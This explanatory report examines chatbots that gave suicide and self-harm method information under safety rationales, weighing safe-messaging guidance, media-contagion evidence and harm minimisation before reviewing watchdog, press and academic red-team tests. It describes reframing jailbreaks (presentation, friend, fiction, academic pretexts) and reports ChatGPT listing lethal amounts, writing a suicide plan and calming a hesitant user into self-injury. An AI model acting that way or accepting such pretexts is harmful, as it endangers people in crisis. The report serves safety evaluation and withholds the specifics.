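# Chatbots that gave suicide and self-harm method information in the name of safety

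## Safe messaging, harm reduction and the point where they conflict

Anyone thinking about suicide or self-harm can call Samaritans free at any hour on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland, or call or text 988 in the United States. Elsewhere, the local emergency number or health service can direct them to a crisis line.

Many people now turn to chatbots when they are distressed. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 24% of American adults reported using chatbots for mental health and 13% of American teenagers reported using generative AI for emotional support. Some of these people tell the chatbot that they want to hurt or kill themselves. Developers generally want their chatbots to respond with sympathy, direct the person to help and withhold method information. Method information is anything that makes suicide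 or self-harm easier to carry out, more lethal or easier to hide. Chatbots have sometimes supplied it anyway and given a reason why doing so was safe, useful or kind.

The safety rationales on record for giving method information are not absurd. Several borrow from harm reduction, a respectable public health tradition that tries to make a risky act less dangerous for people who will do it whatever anyone tells them. The rule against giving method information comes from safe messaging, which is guidance on speaking publicly about suicide without raising the risk of it. The two traditions mostly agree, and both aim to get people talking and help them reach support. They conflict when a person who has said that they want to die asks a question whose answer would protect someone else.

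Self-harm is a wider term than suicide. *Self-harm* (2024), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), uses the term for intentional self-poisoning or injury, whatever the purpose. Many people who self-harm are not trying to die.

### What the guidance asks for, and of whom

The international text on safe messaging is *Preventing suicide* (2023), the fourth version of a handbook that the World Health Organization first issued in 2000 and now produces with the International Association for Suicide Prevention. Its main audience is people who work in the media, such as reporters, editors and photographers, and its secondary audience is everyone who speaks publicly about suicide. It applies the same principles to online and social media.

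Six of the recommendations are things to do and eight are things to avoid. Journalists should give accurate details of where to find help and report how people have coped with suicidal thoughts. They should not give a suicide undue prominence, romanticise it or attribute it to a single cause. They should also not describe the method because, according to WHO, a description makes a vulnerable person more likely to imitate the act. This advice also covers details such as how much of something a person took and how they got it. An editor who still decides to mention the method should do so only once, away from the headline and the opening, and in the most general terms possible.

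Samaritans, the charity that runs the British and Irish helpline, says in its *Media Guidelines for Reporting Suicide* (2026) that journalists should never describe a method as quick, easy, painless or effective. A chatbot that compares methods by their danger, even to warn against the worst of them, is making that kind of assessment. Samaritans also warns that even a hopeful story about someone who survived and recovered can lead to imitation if it mentions the method or the place.

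Samaritans describes its aim as safe public discussion of suicide and expressly rejects shutting conversation down. Orygen, an Australian youth mental health organisation, takes the same view in *#chatsafe*, its guide for young people who post about suicide and self-harm or respond to other people's posts. *Can #chatsafe support parents and carers beyond Australia?* gives the intended age range as 12 to 25. When the second edition came out, Jo Robinson, who heads suicide research at Orygen, said in Orygen's *New chatsafe guidelines help young people* that many people are afraid to raise these subjects in case talking increases the risk, but that talking safely can reduce it.

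The #chatsafe advice rests on expert judgement. *#chatsafe 2.0. updated guidelines to support young people to communicate safely online* (Robinson, Thorn and colleagues, 2023) used the Delphi method for the second edition. In this method, a panel of experts rates candidate statements until it reaches agreement, and 191 items went into the guidelines. *The #chatsafe project. Developing guidelines to help young people communicate safely*, the study behind the first edition, describes the Delphi method as a technique for areas where empirical evidence is limited or absent. Online conversation about suicide is such an area, and there is even less evidence on conversation with chatbots.

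Nobody wrote these documents for a private exchange between a person and a chatbot. #chatsafe comes closest, since it covers what to write back to someone in distress. There are reasons for and against applying the rest to chatbots. Newspaper editors leave out method details to protect the few readers who are at risk. A chatbot user who has stated an intent to die is one of those few, has asked for the details, and can ask follow-up questions until the answer fits their circumstances. But a private reply has no mass audience and involves no celebrity, and publicity is a large part of what the research on news reporting measures.

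### What the evidence supports

The best summary of that research is *Association between suicide reporting in the media and suicide*, which Niederkrotenthaler, Braun and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2020. They found 31 studies that compared deaths by suicide before and after news reports, and pooled the 20 with no more than a moderate risk of bias. They reported the results as rate ratios, where 1 means no change and 1.10 means ten per cent more deaths.

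| What the media reported | Deaths counted | Rate ratio (95% confidence interval) | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suicide of a celebrity | All suicides | 1.13 (1.08 to 1.18) | 14 |
| The method a celebrity used | Suicides by the same method | 1.30 (1.18 to 1.44) | 11 |
| Suicide in general, per extra article | All suicides | 1.002 (0.997 to 1.008) | 5 |

People cite the middle row as evidence of the danger of method detail, but it is easy to read too much into it. The 30% applies to deaths by one method, a smaller base than the 13%. If that method accounted for a quarter of all suicides, a 30% rise in deaths by it would add 7.5% to the total. Some of the people counted in the rise might also have died by another method if they had not read the report. The eleven studies did not compare celebrity deaths with a published method to those without one, so the figure cannot isolate the effect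 of the detail.

The method results also varied widely between studies (I², the share of variation beyond chance, was 72%), and nothing that Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues tested explained the differences. Before-and-after designs cannot prove causation. The team found signs of publication bias in the studies of total suicides, but not in those on method. They left out research on people searching the web for information because such studies can't separate searches for a helpline from searches for a method. This omission matters here because a person typing a question to a chatbot is more like a web searcher than a newspaper reader.

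Still, the pattern is what one would expect if method information caused some of the harm. The researchers propose three routes from a report to a death: identification with the person who died, a growing sense that suicide is a normal response to trouble, and knowledge of a method, which makes it come to mind more readily for someone already considering suicide. A chatbot that answers a method question provides that knowledge, and this route doesn't depend on a celebrity. Coverage of suicide in general (bottom row) showed no association with deaths, although only five studies measured it, mostly over a day or so. That fits the view that the content of what people read matters more than the subject.

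The evidence that media guidelines change reporting is stronger than the evidence that they save lives. *Impact of Media Guidelines on Suicide-Related Reporting Quality and Suicides* (Scotti Requena, Arya and colleagues, 2026) pooled before-and-after studies from 11 countries and regions. After a guideline came out, the share of reports that followed the rule against describing the method rose by about a third (risk ratio 1.33, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.53, from 12 studies). Only three studies had looked at suicides, too few for a firm conclusion. Scotti Requena and colleagues still recommend the guidelines because, they argue, guidelines are unlikely to do harm and may do good.

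WHO counts restricting physical access to lethal means among the main ways to prevent suicide. NICE advises clinicians to work with a patient to remove or restrict those means, and to discuss limiting how much medication a prescriber supplies at one time. This is clinical guidance and not a measured effect. Samaritans gives the main reason for it, which is that most people who attempt suicide survive, and survivors get a second chance at support and treatment that a highly lethal method takes away. Samaritans adds that publicity has in some circumstances brought new and highly lethal methods into a population and raised the total number of deaths. If that is right, people in crisis do not simply swap one method for another with the same result, and both their knowledge of methods and their access to them affect whether they survive.

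### The case for harm minimisation

The opposing argument will be familiar to anyone who has worked with people who self-injure. Many of them injure themselves to get through unbearable feelings, have done so for years, and will do it again soon. Telling them to stop mostly teaches them to hide it, so wounds and infections go untreated and nobody finds out when the feelings turn into something worse. A professional who can talk frankly about making the next injury less severe, rather than only forbidding it, stays in contact with the person.

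Public health workers reached a similar conclusion about drug use long ago, and services now offer clean equipment to people who have no immediate plan to quit. Clinicians apply the same idea, called harm minimisation, to people who repeatedly self-injure. A similar argument for chatbots is that a person who is refused can find the same information on a forum that doesn't mention help, so the refusal protects the company and abandons the user. I don't think this argument is weak, but where it fails, it is because chatbots don't meet the conditions that clinicians attach to harm minimisation.

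NICE sets out those conditions in guideline NG225, which it issued in 2022 and last reviewed in August 2024. Professionals should consider harm minimisation only for someone who is already in continuing care and cannot yet resist the urge to self-harm. It has to be part of a wider plan aimed at recovery. The patient, the family or carers where appropriate, and the wider clinical team should discuss and agree to it first. NICE adds that it will not suit everybody.

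NICE's examples of harm minimisation include distraction and coping strategies, self-care, wound hygiene and aftercare, facts about the complications of self-harm, and the effect of alcohol and drugs on the urge to self-harm. NICE deliberately leaves out advice on how to injure oneself more safely. It acknowledges that many people count such advice as harm minimisation, but states that the guideline "does not make any recommendations about the use of safer self-harm". Its committee looked for evidence on harm minimisation and found none, so it relied on its members' experience for the milder measures, declined to go further and called for research. A watchdog group later obtained advice on safer self-harm from ChatGPT for a fictional teenager.

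Some clinicians and philosophers would go further than NICE, and the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published a debate on the issue in 2017. In *Should healthcare professionals sometimes allow harm?*, Patrick Sullivan argued that allowing some patients to keep injuring themselves within an agreed treatment programme leads to less harm overall than the traditional approach of trying to prevent every injury. He concluded that clinicians sometimes have a moral obligation to allow harm to their patients. The philosopher Hanna Pickard and the psychiatrist Steve Pearce replied in *Balancing costs and benefits* that a clinical perspective does not support the approach outside community settings.

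The central question is whether the benefits of harm reduction outweigh its risks in a given setting. At home, a person who self-injures will usually find a way, and a clinician who insists on abstinence may lose them as a patient. On a ward, people are often there because somebody judged the danger acute, and they live alongside other vulnerable patients. Both sides of the dispute assume that professionals know the patient, that the patient has agreed to a programme, and that somebody will be there the next day to see whether it is working. Even Sullivan's position, the most permissive in the exchange, does not support giving detailed advice to a stranger.

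### What a clinician has and a chatbot lacks

Four things separate the clinician in that debate from a chatbot.

- **An assessment.** Specialists explore why this person self-harms, what else is wrong and how much danger they are in. A chatbot has whatever the user chose to type.
- **A continuing relationship.** NICE wants services to keep changes of staff to a minimum, so that somebody notices when a familiar pattern alters. A chatbot may store facts from earlier conversations, but no person comes to know the patient through them.
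- **Follow-up.** Where safety concerns remain after an episode of self-harm, the guideline calls for aftercare within 48 hours of the assessment. When a chatbot user closes the window, nobody rings the next day.
- **The power to act.** A clinician can bring in the family, involve the patient in removing dangerous items, arrange admission or call an ambulance. A chatbot can urge the user to do these things.

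The last difference is no longer absolute. Moore and colleagues note that in August 2025 OpenAI announced changes, including sending some conversations to human reviewers when a user indicates a risk of physical harm. A reviewer at a software company is still very different from a crisis team that has met the patient.

A schoolteacher may be a better comparison for a chatbot than a clinician. NICE advises teachers, prison staff and others outside health care on what to do when someone who has self-harmed comes to them. They should find out as soon as possible how severe the injury is, how distressed the person is, whether there is any immediate concern for their safety, whether they have a care plan and whether they need a referral. A chatbot could ask all of these questions and continue the conversation. A teacher should not advise a pupil on how to injure themselves next time, and no one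 thinks a teacher who declines to do so has abandoned the pupil.

### A ceiling or a target

A warning might state the amount above which a substance that is harmless in small doses becomes deadly. A person who wants to live would treat that figure as a limit to stay well below, while a person who wants to die would treat it as a target. Grave wording, red type and a helpline number underneath don't change this, because both readers still learn from the figure how much is deadly.

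A little algebra shows what turns on intent. Let *p* be the probability that the person asking wants to die. Let *b* be the harm that the figure prevents if they want to live, and *h* the harm that it does if they don't. Giving the figure helps on balance only if

(1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *h*.

Among everyone who asks such a question with no prior context, *p* may well be small, because most are careful, curious or worried about a child. The inequality can then hold, which is why packaging and reference works carry such figures. Once a user has said in the same conversation that they want to kill themselves, *p* is no longer small, and *h* is a death. The same warning that was sound for the general public is no longer sound for that user.

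Even this overstates the case for giving the figure, because a chatbot could give a warning without a number instead of staying silent. It could say, "If you have taken any of this to hurt yourself, or more than you were meant to, get emergency help now and don't wait to feel ill." That warning gives someone who wants to live nearly all of the protection. Adding the figure would mostly save them a trip to hospital, so *b* should be only the small extra benefit over the numberless warning, and that benefit has to outweigh all of *h*.

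Plenty of information passes this test easily because it lowers risk whatever the person intends. NICE lists topics to discuss with anyone who has self-harmed, including when to seek help, how to deal with injuries and what to do in an emergency. Knowing when to go to hospital doesn't help anyone to die, and it may save someone who has already acted and then changed their mind. Wound care advice and crisis line numbers pass for the same reason. The test depends on how information can be used rather than its topic, so one sentence about a substance can pass while another about the same substance fails. Facts about complications, which NICE allows within a care plan, are a borderline case, because a detailed account of what an injury does to the body can become an account of what makes it fatal.

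Amounts are the clearest example, but other information poses the same problem. A teenager who wants to avoid discovery can use a list of the signs that alert parents to self-harm to learn what to conceal. When a chatbot explains why one act is more survivable than another, both kinds of reader learn which is more lethal.

The hard case is the person who wants to be hurt but does not want to die. They would treat the figure as an upper limit, and withholding it can do them harm, which defenders of harm minimisation are right to count. But a chatbot can't reliably identify this person from a few typed sentences. The wish to die also comes and goes, so someone can sincerely deny it in the afternoon and feel it that night. An assessment is meant to tell these states apart. Withholding the figure can also protect people, because someone who attempts suicide without knowing the lethal threshold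 may survive for that reason.

### Four safety rationales

The reasons that accompany method information in conversations with chatbots fall into four kinds. They call for different replies.

When a user says that they are going to hurt themselves, some replies give advice on doing it with less damage. This is harm minimisation without the conditions that normally apply to it. It assumes that the person would have gone ahead in any case and that the milder act will replace the worse one. In long-term care a clinician can check both assumptions against the patient's history, but in a chat they are guesses. If the user was wavering, or had never self-harmed before, the advice may cause an injury that would not otherwise have happened.

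A warning about what is lethal gives a threshold, a comparison of dangers or an account of what makes an outcome irreversible. It is the clearest case of the ceiling-and-target problem, in which a limit meant to keep people safe can also serve as a target for someone who is suicidal. This is probably the rationale most likely to mislead a well-meaning designer, because the text reads as a safety notice when taken out of the conversation.

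A third kind relies on **a harmless purpose attributed to the user**, such as research, a novel or concern for a friend. It treats the user as safe, rather than the information. Such purposes are often real. Samaritans accepts that a coroner needs explicit detail about the method to reach a verdict, and objects only when journalists pass that detail on to a wide audience. But a coroner's role is on public record, while a chatbot has only the user's word that they are writing a novel. When the user has already said they intend to die, that statement contradicts the harmless purpose and should weigh more. Withholding the method may leave a real novelist with a vaguer chapter, but giving it to a user who is lying may lead to their death.

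It also matters whether the user or the chatbot introduces the purpose. A user may work around a safeguard by reframing, which means repeating a refused request with a different stated purpose. A chatbot may also introduce the purpose itself, either by assuming an innocent one that the user hasn't given or by telling the user which explanation would make an answer possible. When it suggests an explanation, it shows a person in crisis how to get around the safeguard.

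The remaining rationale for giving method information is to keep the user's trust so that they go on talking. A person who gets only a refusal and a helpline number may feel dismissed, and may leave and tell no one else. Robinson's point about safe conversation supports keeping the person talking, but that doesn't require giving method information. A friend or helpline volunteer can talk with someone all night without answering a question about method.

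Longer conversations with a chatbot are not clearly safer either. Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after messages that affirmed a romantic or friendly bond between user and chatbot. The team validated 69 messages in which users disclosed suicidal thoughts. The chatbot frequently acknowledged the users' feelings, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm. One of the 19 died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

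The sample can't show how common any of this is. The participants came forward because something had gone wrong, all of them showed signs of delusional thinking, and a language model did most of the coding, with moderate agreement with the human coders. It is also unclear whether affectionate messages prolong conversations or long conversations lead to affectionate messages. But the logs do undercut the trust rationale's assumption that people are safe while they are talking to the chatbot. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation grows longer, so a reply meant to keep a suicidal person talking may extend the conversation into the stage where those safeguards work least well.

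## Watchdog and press tests of ChatGPT with teenage and ritual personas

In July and August 2025, two separate groups showed that ChatGPT would give advice on self-injury to people posing as ordinary users. A campaign group posed as troubled teenagers, and a team of magazine journalists asked about a ritual. In both tests, ChatGPT included precautions with the advice. Nobody in either test was in danger, so the tests cannot show that a conversation harmed anyone. But both groups published long extracts that show how the advice came about and who supplied the reason for it.

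### Three invented 13-year-olds

*Fake Friend* (August 2025) is a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that investigates online platforms and lobbies for their regulation. The group's researchers registered three ChatGPT accounts as 13-year-olds in the United States. The personas were Bridget, who was depressed and had suicidal thoughts; Sophie, who was fixated on losing weight; and Brad, who wanted to impress his friends with drink and drugs. The accounts used GPT-4o on the free plan, almost entirely with default settings.

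The researchers wrote 20 prompts for each persona, drawing on self-harm forums for Bridget's, and recorded conversations of up to two hours. They also went beyond these prompts, accepting ChatGPT's offers to continue in some direction if they thought the result might be harmful.

CCDH then sent the same 60 prompts to the model 20 times each through its API, the interface that software developers use. It classed 638 of the 1,200 replies (53%) as harmful and put that overall rate at the front of its findings. The rate for suicide and self-harm was lower, at 44% (176 of 400 replies), compared with 50% for substance abuse and 66% for eating disorders.

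### How the refusal gave way

Bridget's conversation turned to self-injury within two minutes. ChatGPT declined to explain how a person might self-injure without serious damage. It expressed sympathy, told her that wanting to avoid serious injury was a good sign, offered other ways to handle the urge and listed crisis lines. Most of this reply was close to accepted practice, since NICE's examples of harm minimisation also include distraction and coping strategies.

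The tester then said the request was for a presentation. ChatGPT thanked her for clarifying and produced an outline for the talk, with a list of harm reduction points for someone who is actively self-harming. It added that the list was not an endorsement and described the points as a temporary measure on the way to support.

That reply combines two inconsistent safety rationales, the harmless purpose the tester supplied and the harm reduction ChatGPT added. Advice on self-harming less dangerously is useful only to someone who self-harms, not to classmates listening to a talk about it. ChatGPT had just been treating Bridget as someone who self-harms, and a teenager with a presentation to give could still be one.

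CCDH describes the five harm reduction points as advice on how to self-injure "safely", but it removed them from the transcript it published. That was responsible, but it means outsiders can't tell whether the points covered wound care, which NICE accepts within a care plan, or safer ways to injure oneself, which NICE deliberately leaves out.

After that, the testers rarely had to mention the presentation. At 40 minutes, Bridget asked about overdose in a girl her age and gave a body weight. ChatGPT welcomed her educational interest and listed several substances with their toxic, and in some cases lethal, amounts. It labelled the list as prevention and ended with advice to keep such substances locked away. A talk for parents could give that advice without any figures. The ceiling-and-target problem is particularly bad here because the figures were for a body like the one the user had described.

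At 65 minutes, ChatGPT wrote a suicide plan for a fictional 13-year-old boy, with steps, times and locations, then wrote slides on the warning signs adults should look for. At 72 minutes, it wrote three goodbye notes. Unlike the notes, the plan is method information, and the fictional name at the top doesn't make it less usable.

In the exchanges that CCDH published from this account, Bridget never says that she wants to hurt or kill herself. The researchers' notes mentioned her depression, but ChatGPT received only her questions, some of them about what "people" or "someone" might do. The case is therefore weaker than one in which the user has stated an intent. It is still more serious than a neutral request for facts, because ChatGPT had already responded to her as someone in pain and stopped doing so as soon as she offered another explanation for her questions.

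The testers also got past refusals by saying a request was for a friend. In other cases they didn't need to give a purpose. When Sophie asked how to hide her eating habits from her family, ChatGPT first warned that secrecy can be a sign of trouble. It then supplied its own justification, recasting the request as a wish for privacy and calling its suggestions non-deceptive, and told her how to avoid notice.

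O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, reviewed more than three hours of the conversations for the Associated Press. They found that, with all three personas, ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity and then gave a detailed, personalised plan for it. It also frequently gave useful information such as a crisis line. Their review confirms that the conversations happened as CCDH described them, but they read CCDH's material and did not run a new test. The article discloses that the Associated Press has a licensing agreement with OpenAI.

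OpenAI told the reporters that it was still refining how ChatGPT recognises and responds to sensitive situations, and that some conversations begin innocently and move into sensitive territory. O'Brien and Ortutay note that the company did not address the findings directly. Its description also doesn't match Bridget's conversation, which was about self-injury almost from the start and moved from an obviously sensitive request to an apparently harmless one.

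### What the 53% measures

CCDH's researchers counted a reply as harmful if it could result in injury or unsafe behaviour. A second researcher checked the coding, and a third helped to settle disagreements. This procedure is reasonable, but the published method mentions no clinician and gives no rate of agreement between coders. The definition of harm is also broad. The prompts on suicide and self-harm included direct questions about lethality, questions about hiding scars, a question about wound healing and requests for poems that glamorise self-injury. Harmful answers to some of these may contain no method information, so the 44% is not the rate at which ChatGPT gave such information.

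The total of 1,200 replies also makes the test look more precise than it was. CCDH reports that 36 of the 60 prompts drew at least one harmful reply from the API, while the other 24 drew none in 20 attempts each. The 638 harmful replies therefore made up 89% of the 720 replies to those 36 prompts. Most prompts drew harmful replies either nearly every time or never.

This supports CCDH's claim that the harmful output is reproducible, but weakens any claim about how common such output is, because the overall percentage depends mostly on which prompts the researchers chose. If the 1,200 replies were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points either way. Treating the 60 prompts as the sample widens it to at least 11, and even that assumes the researchers drew the prompts at random from what teenagers ask, which they did not.

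In the recorded app conversations, 45 of the 60 prompts led to a harmful answer. The API's count was lower, at 36, even though each prompt had 20 chances to produce a harmful answer. The conversations themselves seem a likelier explanation than CCDH's suggestion that the app may have had extra settings or instructions that made the model more compliant. Testers in the app could answer a refusal by giving a new purpose, which ChatGPT could carry forward to the next question. Only one of the 20 prompts on suicide and self-harm included an educational purpose, so the API run mostly left out the technique that had worked best.

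A test with a scripted persona can show that a product will produce a certain answer and how much effort it takes. Bridget's test took very little, which is the strongest finding in *Fake Friend*. Such a test can't show how often real 13-year-olds ask these things, how they phrase them or what they do afterwards. A frightened teenager might stop at the first refusal and ring one of the helpline numbers. She might also say far more about herself than Bridget did, which could make ChatGPT either more careful or more likely to go along with her.

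Imran Ahmed, who runs CCDH, told the Associated Press that a search engine finds existing pages, while ChatGPT combines the information into a plan for one person, who may regard it as a trusted companion. He was responding to the objection that the information is already on the web. The overdose answer supports his claim about personalized plans, but the test can't show whether teenagers trust chatbots, because the teenager was invented.

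### The ritual test

The Atlantic's *ChatGPT Gave Instructions for Murder, Self-Mutilation, and Devil Worship* (2025) describes conversations in which ChatGPT mostly didn't refuse, whereas CCDH's testers had to get round a refusal. A reader had asked ChatGPT about Molech, a Canaanite god associated with child sacrifice, after watching a television programme that mentioned him. The conversation alarmed the reader, and he told the magazine about it. A reporter and two colleagues then had similar conversations on both free and paid versions, starting from bland questions about Molech.

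The reporter asked for help with a ritual offering. One of the ideas ChatGPT listed involved a small self-inflicted injury. She said she wanted to do that and asked where on the body. ChatGPT recommended one place, then accepted a second that it described as more painful and more prone to serious injury. It then gave specific instructions, with advice on hygiene and what to avoid. When she said she was nervous, it gave her a calming breathing exercise to do before she began and told her she could do it.

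The article confirms and quotes both the hygiene advice and the calming advice, which work in different ways. Clean equipment does make an injury less dangerous, but advice on it is harm reduction only if the person is going to injure themselves anyway. Here there was no long-standing habit to make safer, and ChatGPT had suggested the idea itself a few messages earlier.

The calming advice doesn't reduce any physical risk. When someone hesitates before hurting themselves, a friend or clinician has a chance to talk them out of it, and ChatGPT used that chance to help her overcome her hesitation. When a colleague also admitted to being nervous, ChatGPT replied that this was a healthy sign because it showed they were taking the ritual seriously. The reply used the language of emotional support but left the person more likely to go ahead.

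In another exchange, a journalist asked how much blood a person could safely take from themselves. ChatGPT gave an amount it called safe, then emphatically warned against exceeding a stated maximum without medical supervision. Because the warning included the maximum, this is another case of the ceiling-and-target problem.

None of the journalists said they wanted to die, but the reporter did say she wanted to injure herself, which counts as self-harm whatever the purpose. In this respect her case is stronger than Bridget's. ChatGPT gave her a crisis line when she asked for self-injury instructions without mentioning a ritual, but its safeguard did not trigger when she described the same act as religious.

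The Atlantic guesses that the model produced the rituals because it learned from a great deal of online text, presumably including material on demonic self-injury. That would explain the rituals' content but not why the safeguards missed them, except in the general sense that a company can't anticipate every way of approaching a subject. The magazine shared parts of the conversations with OpenAI, which declined an interview. The magazine also disclosed that it has a corporate partnership with OpenAI.

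The evidence is anecdotal, though three people could repeat the results. The article doesn't say how many attempts were made, and it acknowledges that very few queries are likely to lead so easily to such replies. The findings matter because the reader who sent in the tip said he was not trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards.

### GPT-5 against GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 with safe completion, a new training approach in which the model gives the most helpful answer it can within safety limits, rather than either helping fully or refusing. CCDH tested the model in a follow-up, *The Illusion of AI Safety*, published that October. Booth (2025) reports in *ChatGPT upgrade giving more harmful responses, tests show* that the researchers gave the same 120 prompts to GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%).

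Futurism reports that when asked for common methods of self-harm, GPT-4o told the user to get help, while GPT-5 listed six. GPT-5 also offered to help with a fictional suicide note, which GPT-4o had refused to do, and presented this help as safe by saying it would be done "in a safe and creative way". Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* relays CCDH's complaint that GPT-5 often placed its warnings right beside the risky content, making them a token gesture.

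*OpenAI's latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO's research says* (MLex, 2025) summarises CCDH as concluding that safe completion prevents unsafe output less well than the old system of refusals. The sample is too small to support that conclusion. With 120 prompts per model, two equally safe models would show a gap of this size about one time in six, if the two sets of answers were independent. Because both models received the same prompts, a prompt-by-prompt comparison would be a more sensitive test, but it requires the number of prompts on which the models disagreed. GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in much more than this part of its training.

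Quinn reports that CCDH found GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue the conversation in 99% of cases, compared with 9% for GPT-4o, a difference too large to be due to chance. Yet *Fake Friend*, which CCDH had published two months earlier, found follow-up suggestions in 47% of the harmful replies from a version of GPT-4o. Either the model had changed or the two studies counted different things, so their figures can't be compared. An invitation to keep talking may keep a lonely person company after a refusal, but after a reply that gives method information, it may lead to more such information.

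OpenAI replied that the study did not reflect improvements it had made in early October, according to a statement Futurism quotes from *The Guardian*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the update to 3 October and claims a 65% to 80% reduction in replies that fell short of the company's own standard for responding to people in distress. More than 170 mental health experts took part in the work. The claim may well be right, but OpenAI both set the standard and measured the result, and CCDH's test can't confirm or refute it. Common Sense Media (2025), an American group that rates media and technology for families, provides some outside support. It reviewed ChatGPT and three other chatbots and noted recent improvements in how they handled explicit suicide and self-harm content, but still judged them unsafe for teenagers' mental health support.

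### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and announced ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. ChatGPT for Teens is a set of filters, instructions and features that ChatGPT applies to accounts it knows or suspects belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert when the child seems to be in danger.

Common Sense Media's research arm had already tested ChatGPT that July and early August, and it repeated the tests after the launch. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), published in October, covers more than 4,000 prompts, split about evenly between the two rounds, and rates ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

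The mental health test is better designed than CCDH's. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists first reviewed 390 prompts and identified 201 that warranted a crisis resource. Testers then entered the prompts from accounts with a stated age of 13 and recorded what each reply offered.

| What the reply did | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| Referred to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
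| Gave any crisis line, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Named a crisis line (suicide and self-harm prompts only) | 88% | 77% |
| Gave any resource (suicide and self-harm prompts only) | 88% | 88% |

The institute's headline finding is that ChatGPT missed more than one in four warranted referrals after the launch, with 26% of replies giving no resource at all. Before the launch the figure was 23%, a difference of about six prompts, so the new product did about as well as the old one on this measure. For suicide and self-harm prompts, the figure was 12% both times. The share of replies that named a crisis line fell more clearly, mostly because of prompts about depression, mood, mania and psychosis. On depression prompts, it fell from 63% to 3%.

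ChatGPT for Teens also asked questions much less often, which may matter more to the question of method information because asking is the one part of an assessment that a chatbot can carry out. Before the launch, nearly every reply to these 201 prompts contained a question, usually to check whether the teenager was safe at that moment. Afterwards, 13% of replies did.

The institute's findings on alerts and crisis support concern missing help and include no reply that gave method information. The clinical reviewers praised several refusals. ChatGPT declined to give a 13-year-old with an eating disorder a minimum calorie figure, and it would not help her hide a symptom from her mother. Another persona, a 13-year-old who self-harmed, opened by asking how to injure herself more severely. ChatGPT redirected her, and she spent the rest of the conversation presenting the request as schoolwork and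 then as a household task. The institute does not report that any of these attempts succeeded, whereas a single mention of a presentation had worked a year earlier.

A tester described symptoms of psychosis, then claimed to have been joking and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT recommended talking to an adult but also agreed to remove the disclosures from its memory. As with Bridget, a later reassurance displaced an earlier warning sign.

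The sharpest dispute was over the alerts to parents. The testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent's, and held conversations of up to an hour about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. Every conversation contained explicit disclosures, but no parent received an alert for these accounts. Four alerts arrived during longer tests, on accounts that had discussed these subjects for weeks. Two came before the launch, one three hours and the other three days after the first serious disclosure. The two after the launch came within an hour.

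OpenAI told the institute that accounts must be linked for about three hours before a parent can receive alerts, and then added this to its help pages. The company also said that a technical problem may have caused a delay, according to Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. OpenAI staff review every flagged conversation before an alert goes out and aim to reach the parent within an hour. Yeni Şafak's *Study warns ChatGPT for Teens poses 'unacceptable risk' to children* adds that the institute had checked with OpenAI beforehand that the teen features were fully live.

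The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the seriousness of what a teenager says. Its test can't fully separate this from OpenAI's explanation, because the new accounts had short histories and some had also been linked recently. The institute replies that other accounts in the test had been linked for more than three hours and also produced no alerts. This counts against OpenAI's explanation, but the institute does not say how many such accounts there were. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account because they are worried that night gets no alerts for the first three hours, and the help pages did not mention this gap until the institute complained.

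The institute acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so it can't attribute every difference to the teen features. It did not measure agreement between its scorers. It takes money from industry and philanthropy, and Engadget names the OpenAI Foundation among its funders, so its funding does not easily explain such a harsh verdict on OpenAI's product.

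## Northeastern University's tests of academic framing

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's tester got past a refusal by mentioning a presentation, but in the published exchanges she never said that she wanted to hurt herself. Annika Schoene and Cansu Canca of Northeastern University in Boston tested a request that should be easier to refuse, because the user reveals the intent before giving an academic reason. In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, published in July 2025, they found that several widely used chatbots gave method information anyway. Schoene is the technical lead of the university's Responsible AI Practice, and Canca, a philosopher, directs it.

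### Two scripts and six systems

Schoene and Canca wrote two scripts, one of nine messages about self-harm and one of eleven about suicide. In each, the user asks for a method, reframes the request as hypothetical or academic, and then presses for more detail. The researchers developed the scripts by hand, trying different phrasings and orders on several chatbots. They adjusted the wording slightly for some systems and stopped early with any that kept declining.

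The table counts from the tester's first message.

| System | Self-harm script | Suicide script |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, paid | Failed, after message 5 | Failed, at message 3 |
| ChatGPT-4o, free | Held | Held |
| Perplexity AI | Failed, from message 2 | Failed, message not reported |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Failed, around message 6 | Held |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Counted as failed, after message 6 | Held |
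| Pi | Held | Held |

Schoene and Canca counted very different replies as failures. Perplexity listed methods of self-harm and what people use for them. Gemini gave overviews of methods, then refused to turn them into a detailed list because someone could misuse it. Claude gave more general information about self-harm but, according to the researchers, named no methods or tools. Schoene and Canca acknowledge that they had no rigorous threshold for failure. If Claude's reply counts as a pass, three systems failed on self-harm and two on suicide, and the paper's conclusion that chatbots give self-harm methods more readily than suicide methods depends on Gemini alone. The researchers also write in the introduction that five of the six systems failed at least one test, but their results show four.

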